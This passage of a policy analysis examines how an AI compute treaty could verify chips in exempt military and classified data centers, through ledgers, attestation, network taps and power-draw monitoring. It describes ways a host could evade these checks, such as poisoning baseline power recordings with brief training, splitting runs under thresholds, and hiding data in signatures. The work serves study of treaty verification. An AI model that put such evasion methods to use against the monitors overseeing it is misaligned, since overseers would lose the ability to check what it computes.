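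Claims that the PLA uses Chinese clouds directly are much weaker. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the allegation, and Alibaba denied it. Earlier that year an unnamed US official told Reuters that the AI developer DeepSeek was assisting China's military and intelligence services. The Pentagon has put Tencent on its list of "Chinese military companies", a designation Tencent disputes. The listing is a legal finding that can rest on grounds other than hosting military data.

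Some PLA work quite likely runs on commercial clouds, given the contracts and a 2017 law that obliges Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. But none of this evidence identifies a Chinese counterpart to Amazon's Top Secret regions by name, opening date and classification level. American negotiators would know far less about the Chinese facilities they were exempting than China knows about the American ones.

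### A broad exemption, a narrow one or none

A broad exemption would leave out everything that a state identifies as military or intelligence computing. Its supporters' best argument is that the great powers may not sign an agreement without it. Disclosing the number and location of military chips could help an enemy estimate a country's capabilities or choose targets. Existing AI laws also already exempt military use. If the main worry is commercial developers racing each other, an agreement with this exemption would still cover most publicly known frontier training.

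Such an exemption works poorly when China uses it too. Beijing could designate a commercial campus as a military reserve, and Washington would have no contract or accreditation record to challenge. China would have the same complaint about Amazon's planned expansion, which mixes classified and unclassified capacity. Each side would then have a reason to move training into exempt facilities in case the other did. A broad exemption would work mainly for an agreement about commercial products, where neither side needs to know the other's total computing.

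At the other extreme, a state would declare and open all its large clusters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports monitoring the computing used to develop military AI in all participating countries. It hypothesizes that computing power tracks some risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If so, military clusters would be the last ones to exempt. For anyone who fears superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues do, it doesn't matter whether the customer is an army, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous.

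A rule with no exemption is reciprocal on paper, and it avoids the question of whether an Alibaba data hall is military. In practice, each side would have to let foreigners verify computers that hold its war plans. Managed access might reduce the exposure, but a state that expected to lose secrets would probably either refuse to sign or hide a cluster. China might also consider the bargain unequal if its military sites are less well known than America's, because declaring them would reveal more.

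A narrow exemption would adapt paragraph 14. It would cover only accredited networks with a government customer, and the state would have to:

- declare the total number of exempt H100-equivalents and the sites that hold them, in confidence;
- keep that total below an agreed cap;
- do no training above an agreed size on exempt chips;
- return chips to monitoring when they leave, and declare any model that leaves with or without them.

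*Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper on military uses of general-purpose AI, argues that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether, partly because commercial models learn from personal data that an adversary could exploit. Separate models would make it much easier to define which computing is exempt, but militaries would have to pretrain their own. That would increase exempt training and remove the main reason for keeping the exemption small. For verification, it is better for militaries to keep using models trained in monitored data centers.

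The narrow version handles the Chinese case best. If the PLA rents a hall from Alibaba, China can exempt that hall, but its chips count toward China's cap and the rest of Alibaba's campus stays monitored. Neither government has to prove or deny the allegations about past use. Setting the cap would be contentious. A cap of one percent of each country's chips would let the country with more chips exempt more. If one side had five million H100-equivalents and the other one million, the first could exempt 50,000 and the second 10,000. An equal number for both would avoid that, though the side with more military users would object.

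The ban on large training runs is the condition most open to cheating, because it concerns what happens inside the exempt network. A state that accepted the cap on exempt chips but refused all checks on how they were used could still train models on every chip the cap allowed. Negotiators who expect such a refusal should therefore base the cap on how much training the exempt chips could do in a year, and accept that some military users may have to wait for their answers.

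## Counting the chips in exempt and monitored computing

To enforce a cap on exempt chips, the parties need to count both those chips and the monitored chips that someone might pass off as exempt. AI chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A ledger of them can have missing or false entries, but no measurement error. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested borrowing the accountancy reports that nuclear inspectors use, backed by cameras and inspections, and tentatively judged that such a system could be highly reliable. But it assumed that inspectors could enter the data centers, which they normally can't do in a classified region.

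### From the factory to the scrapyard

The count starts with production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory used alongside them, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft agreement would track chips through fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly, and would halt production wherever tracking was not feasible. For China, part of the count would have to start in Chinese factories. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the world's stock of AI chips.

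Sales are harder to track, because Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors. A chain of custody handles this by making each holder sign for the chip. In Belfield's version, the last holder to sign is responsible if the chip disappears. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own use. Those chips may never have an outside buyer, so inspectors would need records from the companies' manufacturing partners.

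Suppliers usually record revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may just be a company that assembles servers. After final delivery, it can take weeks or months to get the chips running, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The ledger therefore needs an entry for chips in storage. Otherwise a company could build up a stock that appears neither in its supplier's inventory nor in its data centers.

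Next, the provider assigns each server to a commercial or a classified region. Outsiders cannot trace the chips past this point, because only the provider's inventory records which region each server went to. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs probably got their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is probably right, but tracing the chips in a classified Amazon region leads only to Amazon, which has millions of other customers.

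Chips can also move after installation. The draft agreement requires advance notice and approval for each transfer and lets inspectors watch. An exempt region would need these rules for chips entering and leaving it. If inspectors recorded only arrivals, a company could take chips out of the region and run them somewhere that appeared on neither list.

The count has to include broken chips because technicians could repair some of them. If 3 percent of a million chips failed each year (an illustrative rate), 30,000 more broken chips would accumulate annually. The draft therefore treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and bans the resale of parts without permission. In a classified region, security staff will probably want to destroy hardware themselves. They might agree to destroy the parts that could hold data and then show inspectors the remains with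 the serial numbers.

### What a declaration would add

With these records, inspectors can calculate a balance for each company:

unexplained chips = chips bought − chips counted in monitored data centers − chips sold or certified as destroyed − chips declared exempt

Suppose a company has bought 1 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors count 850,000 in its commercial data centers and have records showing that it sold or destroyed another 40,000, which leaves 110,000. If the government declares that 100,000 are exempt, the inspectors know that 10,000 are missing. If the government doesn't declare a number, all 110,000 can pass as exempt.

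A dishonest government could declare 110,000 chips in the exempt hall while keeping 10,000 of them in an unlisted warehouse, and the balance would still come to zero. So inspectors would also have to count what goes in and out of the hall. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants without entering the plants. A similar check at the gate of a classified region could count server racks without revealing what they compute. It would work best for new regions, because inspectors did not see the chips arrive at existing ones.

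The balance also depends on a complete count of purchases. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A supplier's records would list those chips under some other buyer, so China could put them in a military data center without creating a discrepancy in any Chinese company's balance.

A government could make its declaration in several forms, which differ in how much they give away.

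| Declaration | Use in accounting | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total for each site | Balances the books for each hall | Size, growth and location of exempt computing |
| Exact national total | Balances the country's books, but not each site's | Overall size and growth |
| Range | Leaves a gap as wide as the range | Rough size |
| Sealed figure | Stops the government from changing the number later | Only what the government chooses to prove about the number |

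If a government declares its number of exempt chips as a range, a range wide enough to protect the secret can also hide a training run. For example, if it declared 100,000 to 200,000 exempt chips, the 100,000 in doubt could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, assuming they were H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed.

The government seals a figure by adding random digits to it and putting the result through a formula that produces a short code. The other side keeps the code but cannot work out the number from it. If the government later reveals the number and the digits, anyone can check that they produce the same code. The government could also use a technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the sealed number is below the cap without revealing it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) tested a system of this kind for American and Russian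 warhead records. It estimated that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up about 22 gigabytes, so the amount of data is not an obstacle. However, the proofs show only that the entries are consistent with each other, so a government could still seal false numbers.

Sealing the exempt total also achieves little if rivals can see the other counts. A rival that knows how many chips Amazon bought and how many are in its commercial halls can subtract to find the exempt total. To prevent this, Amazon would have to seal its purchases or its commercial counts as well, which would make the accounting of monitored chips harder to check.

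It is probably better to disclose the national total. Baker and colleagues argue that declaring who owns chips is much less sensitive than declaring how they are used, which would expose models and algorithms. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker. Site totals are more sensitive than a national total, but the parties to an AI agreement could exchange them in confidence, as Washington and Moscow did with the coordinates of strategic weapons under the START I treaty.

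### How small an error matters

Amazon's planned expansion for US government customers gives a sense of how accurate the count must be. The example makes these assumptions:

- Amazon builds the full 1.3 gigawatts, and this figure includes cooling and other overhead.
- All of it powers AI chips equivalent to H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, and a data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.
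- Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 40 percent of its top speed.
- The chips run without interruption and have good enough connections to work on a single training run.

The site would then hold about 930,000 H100-equivalents (1.3 million kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts). The table shows how quickly they could reach three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP, from California's law; 10^25, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses as an initial ceiling; and 10^24, above which Scher and colleagues would ban new training.

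| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on all 930,000 chips | Time on 5 percent of them | Chips needed to finish in a year | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3.1 days | 62 days | 7,900 | 0.85% |
| 10^25 | 7.5 hours | 6.2 days | 790 | 0.085% |
| 10^24 | 45 minutes | 15 hours | 79 | 0.0085% |

A ledger that accounted for 99 percent of the chips would not be good enough, because the missing 1 percent could finish a 10^26 run in about ten months. At the 10^24 threshold, the inspectors would have to notice ten eight-chip servers missing from a stock of more than 100,000.

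Scher and colleagues make the fairly cautious assumption that developers train with less precise numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and reach 50 percent of the chip's top speed. At that rate, about 3,200 H100s could finish the 10^26 run in a year.

Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. The megawatt figures leave out cooling. With 20 percent added for overhead, the site needed about 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2026, the same as in the example, and would need about 0.5 in 2028. At the 2028 rate, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

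On the other hand, much of Amazon's capacity will serve unclassified work or ordinary supercomputing, so the next table adds cases in which only a fifth of that capacity is used for classified AI. The last three columns show what share of the chips would be enough to finish each run in a year.

| Case | H100-equivalents | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.3 gigawatts, today's efficiency | 930,000 | 0.85% | 0.085% | 0.0085% |
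| All 1.3 gigawatts, 2028 efficiency | 2.5 million | 0.32% | 0.032% | 0.0032% |
| One-fifth, today's efficiency | 190,000 | 4.3% | 0.43% | 0.043% |
| One-fifth, 2028 efficiency | 500,000 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |

The percentages vary a lot from row to row, but a year-long 10^26 run needs about 7,900 H100-equivalents in every row. An agreement should therefore state the permitted error as an amount of computing power, because a fixed percentage would allow bigger losses as the exempt stock grew.

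The limit for each company must be even lower, because a government could combine chips missing from several places. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each part of the verification, so that two small violations cannot add up to a large one. That would cut the national allowance to about 4,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,000 for each of the four hyperscalers.

Inspectors can reach this accuracy without checking every chip. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because frontier training needs so many chips. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the ledger and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. In the 930,000-chip example, a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip requires a sample of about 350 chips for the 10^26 threshold,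 3,500 for 10^25 and 35,000 for 10^24. So Belfield is right about the highest threshold, but the audit would be a huge job at the lowest. The sample must also include exempt chips, because otherwise a cheating company would list the missing ones as exempt.

### What outsiders can estimate

Without access to the ledger, analysts can estimate the size of a data center from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers describes how its staff count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, work out how much heat they can remove, and convert that into electric power and then into chips. They also use building permits and permits for backup generators. At one Google building in Omaha, the estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling almost exactly matched a permit, but analysts first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken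 one type of cooler for another.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site with 930,000 chips, an error of that size could produce an estimate as low as 660,000 or as high as 1.3 million, and a mistake about the type of chip would add to the error. Amazon's chips are especially hard to count. The company's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. It is unclear whether Amazon uses this design for its classified regions.

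Sales figures are no more precise. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for chip sales mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it is least confident about Trainium. Its *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, which hold an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in total, and assumes that these are perhaps half of all the Trainium2 chips in use. If the true share were 40 percent, the total would be 3.3 million, and if it were 60 percent, 2.2 million. An analyst who subtracted Amazon's known commercial chips from its total to estimate its classified ones would start with an uncertainty of about a million chips.

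Ownership data have the same problem. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Google owned TPUs, its own AI chips, equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The difference between those bounds, 1.4 million, is nearly 180 times the 7,900 chips in the example. Rented chips are also listed under the cloud company that owns them, so chips an intelligence agency rents from Amazon count as Amazon's. Epoch AI has since begun to estimate who uses the chips, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers only five AI developers and no government agencies.

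Outside evidence can still expose a large lie. If a government declared 50,000 exempt H100s at a site with enough cooling for 300 megawatts, even a big error in the estimate would leave most of the capacity unexplained. But an agreement would need a method both sides could repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public documentation does not explain in detail how to analyze satellite images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

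### *How to Catch a GPU* on a mixed campus

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the most systematic study of what such methods can find. It divides enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. It argues that as a forbidden cluster gets smaller, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impossible. Satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, which the paper equates with 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at a hundredth the whole cluster fits in a 12-meter container. If a government is actively hiding a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

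The 10-megawatt figure is plausible but rests on a single open-source study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The study's image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The conversion into chips is also out of date. It assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, while the Omaha figures imply 1.4 kilowatts today and about 0.5 in 2028. A site with the 7,900 H100-equivalents needed for a year-long 10^26 run would draw about 11 megawatts today, just above the 10-megawatt limit, but only about 4 in 2028. Satellites could therefore miss a hidden site of this kind within two years, even if the agreement's thresholds stayed the same.

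Public coverage of known sites has improved. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (probably H100-equivalents, judging from Epoch AI's own totals). By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI had also traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit does not apply to chips in a classified region that a company owns. Amazon's classified chips, for example, are presumably among the 15.7 million because Amazon owns them.

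Suppose a campus has commercial halls that use 240 megawatts and a classified hall that uses 60. A satellite would easily find the campus, so it would not count as hidden. But with Epoch AI's usual error, an outside estimate of the 300-megawatt total could be anywhere from 214 to 420 megawatts. Even if inspectors knew the commercial figure exactly, subtracting it would put the classified hall somewhere between zero and 180 megawatts. That range is too wide to reveal the 11 megawatts needed for a secret 10^26 run.

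Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme has no category for the classified hall, because it treats chips as either monitored or hidden, and the hall's chips would be known but unmonitored. Baker and colleagues come closer by listing undeclared clusters inside known data centers as a separate problem from secret sites. The exemption also weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that tracking new chips works at almost any threshold. They assume that each chip can be tracked to a monitored facility. If chips can be tracked only as far as the entrance to an exempt hall, a lower threshold means that fewer missing chips are enough for a violation.

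A separate electricity meter for the classified hall would help more than better satellite images. At 60 megawatts, a meter accurate to 1 percent would be off by at most 0.6 megawatts, about the power used by 430 H100s. It would not register chips that were switched off, and inspectors would still need to know which chip models were drawing the power.

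## Checking chip use inside an air-gapped region

Even a complete count of the chips in a classified hall would not show what they compute. On an open network, inspectors could begin with remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement of its identity and software to another computer, the verifier. An air gap cuts the connection between the chip and the verifier. Most substitutes either rely on the host government's honesty or put equipment close to its secrets.

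### How attestation works

Each chip contains a private key, a secret number with which it signs messages. The manufacturer issues a matching certificate, which anyone can use to check the signature. The developer who wrote *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, describes roughly these steps:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the chip.
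2. A processor on the chip measures the firmware and driver, the software that controls the chip. Each measurement is a short code that would change if anyone altered the software.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with its private key and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks that the chip's certificate comes from the manufacturer and that the manufacturer has not revoked it.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate.
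6. The verifier compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values for approved software.

The nonce prevents the host from passing off an old reply as a new one. Revoking a private key that someone has copied out of a chip prevents them from using it to make another computer pass for that chip.

A successful check shows that a genuine chip was running approved software when it replied, but not what the chip was working on. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes an overall pass or fail, the nonce, and the certificate's expiry date and revocation status. A chip that sorts intercepted messages and one that trains a commercial chatbot could produce identical results.

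Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which the approved software would also record the code, data and model that each job used and sign a certificate for the job. A counter in secure storage would show whether the host had deleted any certificates. A limited version is already open source. But the software would have to recognize model weights and training data that the host had disguised, and nobody has solved that problem.

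The chips may not be secure enough either. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security component in 2020. NVIDIA's system is hard for outsiders to judge because the company has not published full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together its workings from scattered sources. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust an American manufacturer not to issue false certificates for the US government, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei.

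### Steps that need a connection

| Function | Why it needs a connection | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation check | The verifier asks the manufacturer whether a certificate is still valid | Works only with a stored list, which goes out of date |
| Renewable license | The chip reports its work and receives permission to continue | Stops unless someone carries both messages across |
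| Location check | Servers outside time the chip's replies | Fails |
| Continuous reporting | The verifier sends queries at random times and expects fast replies | Fails from outside, but can work from inside |

Commercial products already offer a way around the first problem. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support attestation, and its Rubin chips will too, according to Red Hat (2026). The ordinary tools still need the internet. The program in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares the measurements on site but contacts NVIDIA's cloud for reference values and revocation status, and Intel describes the same dependence in its own local verifier for NVIDIA chips. For air-gapped systems, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores this information on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with the company to get it, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.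 It is unclear whether any classified region uses it.

The stored information has to be recent. If a region imports a new revocation list on the first of each month and NVIDIA revokes a stolen key on the second, the verifier will accept that key for about four more weeks. The host also controls the imports, so it could deliberately keep using an old list. Inspectors would need to see the date and signature of the list used for each result.

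Renewable licenses are harder to adapt. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip would lose some of its functions unless it regularly received confirmation that its reports had arrived. "Offline" means only that the chip doesn't need a constant connection. Koopmanschap and Barten found this scheme in three of the eight proposals for AI agreements they compared. A military is unlikely to let a rival disable its computers during a war by withholding a license. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder form, in which a small set of the host's own chips would grant the licenses while inspectors monitored all communication with that set. The inspectors would know about each license but could not refuse it. In a classified region, however, they would have to do this monitoring from inside.

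A location check uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be. In optical fiber a signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometers of the server that sent the query. Scher and Thiergart warn that the check depends on the chip's private key staying secret, since a computer near the server could use a copied key to answer for a chip elsewhere. The check does not work if the chip cannot reply. A server inside the region could time the replies, but the inspectors would first have to confirm where that server was.

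For continuous reporting, Baker and colleagues consider random queries that require a fast reply, but note that these may be incompatible with an air gap. They also propose a hardware counter that would record how many clock cycles the chip ran without approved firmware. The counter suits a classified region better because it would work in isolation and inspectors could ask for its value once a month, but it would probably require new chips.

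### A verifier inside the region

The simplest substitute is to put the verifier on the classified side of the air gap. It would send nonces to the chips, check the replies against stored reference values and keep a record. Trust Outpost already does something close to this. Outsiders would learn nothing from the record until the host released it. A full copy would be sensitive because it would list every chip and its software version, which an attacker could check for known weaknesses.

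The inspectors would have to choose the nonces, because otherwise the host could collect good replies in advance and release them later. Getting nonces into the region is fairly easy, since software updates already enter by one-way transfer, but the replies would have to pass the host's security review on the way out. If that review took three days, the inspectors would know only that the chips had run approved software at some moment during that time. The host could run something else for the rest of the month unless the chips had a counter like the one Baker and colleagues propose.

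The host could release a short signed summary on a fixed date instead of the full replies. This needs little new technology, and the cloud companies already send billing totals out of classified regions. A summary with a fixed length and format would reveal very little about military work. However, some signatures contain random digits, and a malicious verifier could hide stolen data in them or in the exact time of sending. Most of these channels would be closed if both sides generated the random digits together and a separate device sent the summary at a set time.

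If a verifier broke down, it would produce errors or stop reporting, so inspectors should treat a missing summary as a failed check. But if the host secretly altered the verifier, it would keep sending good results, and inspectors could not detect the alteration from the summary.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Taps inside a cluster could record samples of the traffic between chips for comparison with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think that taps on individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss more of the traffic. At 100 gigabytes per second, each would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. No one has yet shown how to prove from the samples that a cluster ran only its declared work. The taps would also copy the most secret material in the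 building, such as the contents of intercepted messages.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping only the links between a data center and the outside world. Their device would work in three stages:

1. It removes or replaces details in which the host could hide data, such as connection numbers and the timing of packets.
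2. It computes a hash of the remaining content, the same kind of short code that could seal a chip total, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The host stores the content. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the host sends the matching content to a secure facility, which checks it and reports the result.

A passive optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the host can confirm that they receive only hashes. If the host misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The device does not exist yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

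The design assumes a data center that serves commercial customers, and it would fit a classified region less well. It would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the cables, but it would not prevent the training itself. The number and timing of the hashes would reveal how busy the region was, which might warn a rival of a coming operation. An outsider could guess the content of a short, predictable message by hashing likely versions until one matched, although adding secret random digits to each message would prevent this. The third stage is the main obstacle, because the host would have to send classified content to a facility that foreign inspectors helped to secure.

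Some failures would be obvious, such as content that is missing or doesn't match its hash. But data could bypass the tap without any sign, through a cable the inspectors didn't know about or on a drive in someone's pocket.

### Measuring the amount of computing from power use

A power sensor sits outside the chips and doesn't depend on their keys or software. The host can make the readings misleading only by changing the computation itself. In 2026, researchers tried using such sensors to measure how much computing took place and to recognize what kind it was.

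The first use is weaker than it looks. Every operation costs energy, so the total energy might seem to limit the number of operations. But the cost of an operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's clock speed, and the host controls all three. It can declare work that could have been expensive, do it cheaply and spend the remaining energy on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived the most that a perfect meter could miss. Baker also led the RAND paper that proposed such sensors. As far as energy is concerned, the limit is:

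hidden operations = [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty about overhead energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one used as little as 0.51. Suppose the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The first part of the formula then allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 90 percent of capacity, and the overhead adds about 26 percent, for a total of 116 percent. That much hidden work can fit into the remaining 58 percent of the chip's time because it may use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast.

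That is a theoretical worst case. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of a chip's capacity without raising total energy use above what legitimate work could use. The hidden work was 8-bit arithmetic, which takes relatively little energy. Frontier training normally needs formats that take more, so a host could hide less of it.

Inspectors can lower the limit if they know more:

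| What the inspectors also know or assume | Most that could be hidden, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Only the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| The hidden work consists of real language-model calculations like those in the test | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

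Each row includes the conditions above it. The second row's conditions cannot be met yet because nobody has a deployable way to learn a chip's clock speed from outside, and without that speed the limit stays at about 100 percent. Even 5.9 percent would be a lot at a large site. The paper does not show that this figure holds for a whole region of H100s, but if it did, a region with 54,000 of them could hide 10^26 operations in a year.

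### Recognizing training from power use

The second use looks more promising because training has a distinctive rhythm. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) stated that nobody had systematically tested this kind of recognition against deliberate evasion, but several studies have since done so.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second. The method needs no access to code, model weights or data. It was right about 98 percent of the time on average but caught only 43 percent of the disguised training that was hardest to detect. The host's own software supplies the readings, so a dishonest host could forge them or replay old ones.

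In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. A classifier used the probe's readings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They then tried four ways to disguise training. The most successful mixed small weight updates into a stream of ordinary inference, and the classifier detected 48 to 88 percent of these runs, depending on the model. Adding a second test, for the brief dip in power at each update, raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

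Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that GPUs drew during declared work and set a system to flag anything else, rather than teaching a classifier to recognize training. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

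This method would suit a classified region that had declared it would only run finished models, but it depends heavily on the initial recordings. Kimpson found that mistakes in them can cause two kinds of failure:

- If the inspectors leave out a declared activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly while that activity runs. With idle time missing from the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of it. Inspectors would notice at once.
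- If the host secretly trains a model during the recordings, the system learns to accept training. Adding just 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide the best-disguised run completely. There were no extra alarms, so the inspectors would not notice.

Inspectors therefore have to watch the recordings being made and test the alarm from time to time with training runs they arrange themselves. These runs have to resemble disguised training, because in the second case the system still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training.

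The trial used one chip and one very small model, with 168 million parameters. An intelligence agency would run many models and change them often. Every new activity would set off the alarm unless it had been recorded, and a foreign inspector would have to be present while the agency demonstrated its secret workloads.

One slow meter for a whole hall would be less intrusive. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the hall's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a meter that takes two readings a second could pick up this rhythm. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73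 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

Nobody has published a test of this method on a real data center. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as physical simulations, also sets off the alarm, and classified halls may run a lot of it.

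Power readings can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which physical signals from chips exposed the structure and weights of AI models, and users' text. A meter that takes two readings a second would capture far less than their probe, which took ten million a second, but it would still show when the hall was busy.

### Re-running samples on a trusted cluster

Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that both sides help secure. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, while the host controls the room, shields it against radio signals and limits what leaves it. The host hands over the code, data and intermediate results of a declared job. The cluster re-runs randomly chosen parts, compares the results with the host's and releases little more than a pass or fail.

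The cluster can't check work that the host never declared, so it needs a power sensor or an attested record to show that no work is missing. A comparison would reveal mismatched records, but a host might construct false ones that pass. AI calculations also vary slightly between runs, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary trusted infrastructure a "tall order", and Baker and colleagues list these clusters among the things still to be built.

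For military work, this method produces the smallest output but requires the most sensitive input. To check a model an agency had fine-tuned on intercepted messages, the host would have to load those messages onto computers supplied by a rival. Afterward, the host would probably want to destroy the computers, while the inspectors would want to examine them for tampering. The parties could exclude the most sensitive jobs from the random selection, but then a cheating host would put its forbidden training in that category.

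Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do the checking, since their operators could wipe their memory afterward. It is unclear when agents will be reliable enough, and both sides would have to trust the same agent.

### "No job above the threshold"

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training job in a classified region may use more than 10^24 FLOP. A verifier inside each region collects signed records from the chips. The only data that leaves the region is one signed message a month, "no job above the threshold".

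The signed message would take little effort to send and would reveal almost nothing about military work. But a signature shows only who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, so the host could still sign a false statement.

The message could also be true but misleading. A region with 10,000 H100s, as in the earlier example, can do about 10^25 FLOP in a month. The host could divide a large training run into a dozen jobs, each just under the threshold and each continuing from the last, and truthfully report that no job exceeded it. The rule would have to limit the total computing used to train each model. The software must also distinguish training from inference, because the 100,000 analysts with AI agents in the earlier example would use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a month on inference alone.

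For the message to mean anything, the inspectors must trust that:

- the list of chips in the region is complete;
- nobody, including the manufacturer, has copied the chips' private keys or the key that signs the message;
- the approved software ran on every chip for the whole month and recorded every job;
- the software recognizes disguised training and connects jobs that belong to the same model;
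- the host released the verifier's real result.

The host must trust that:

- the message and its signature contain no hidden data;
- the verifier has no hidden functions for spying or sabotage;
- the inspectors will not treat a technical fault as proof of cheating;
- the other country's message depends on equally strict checks.

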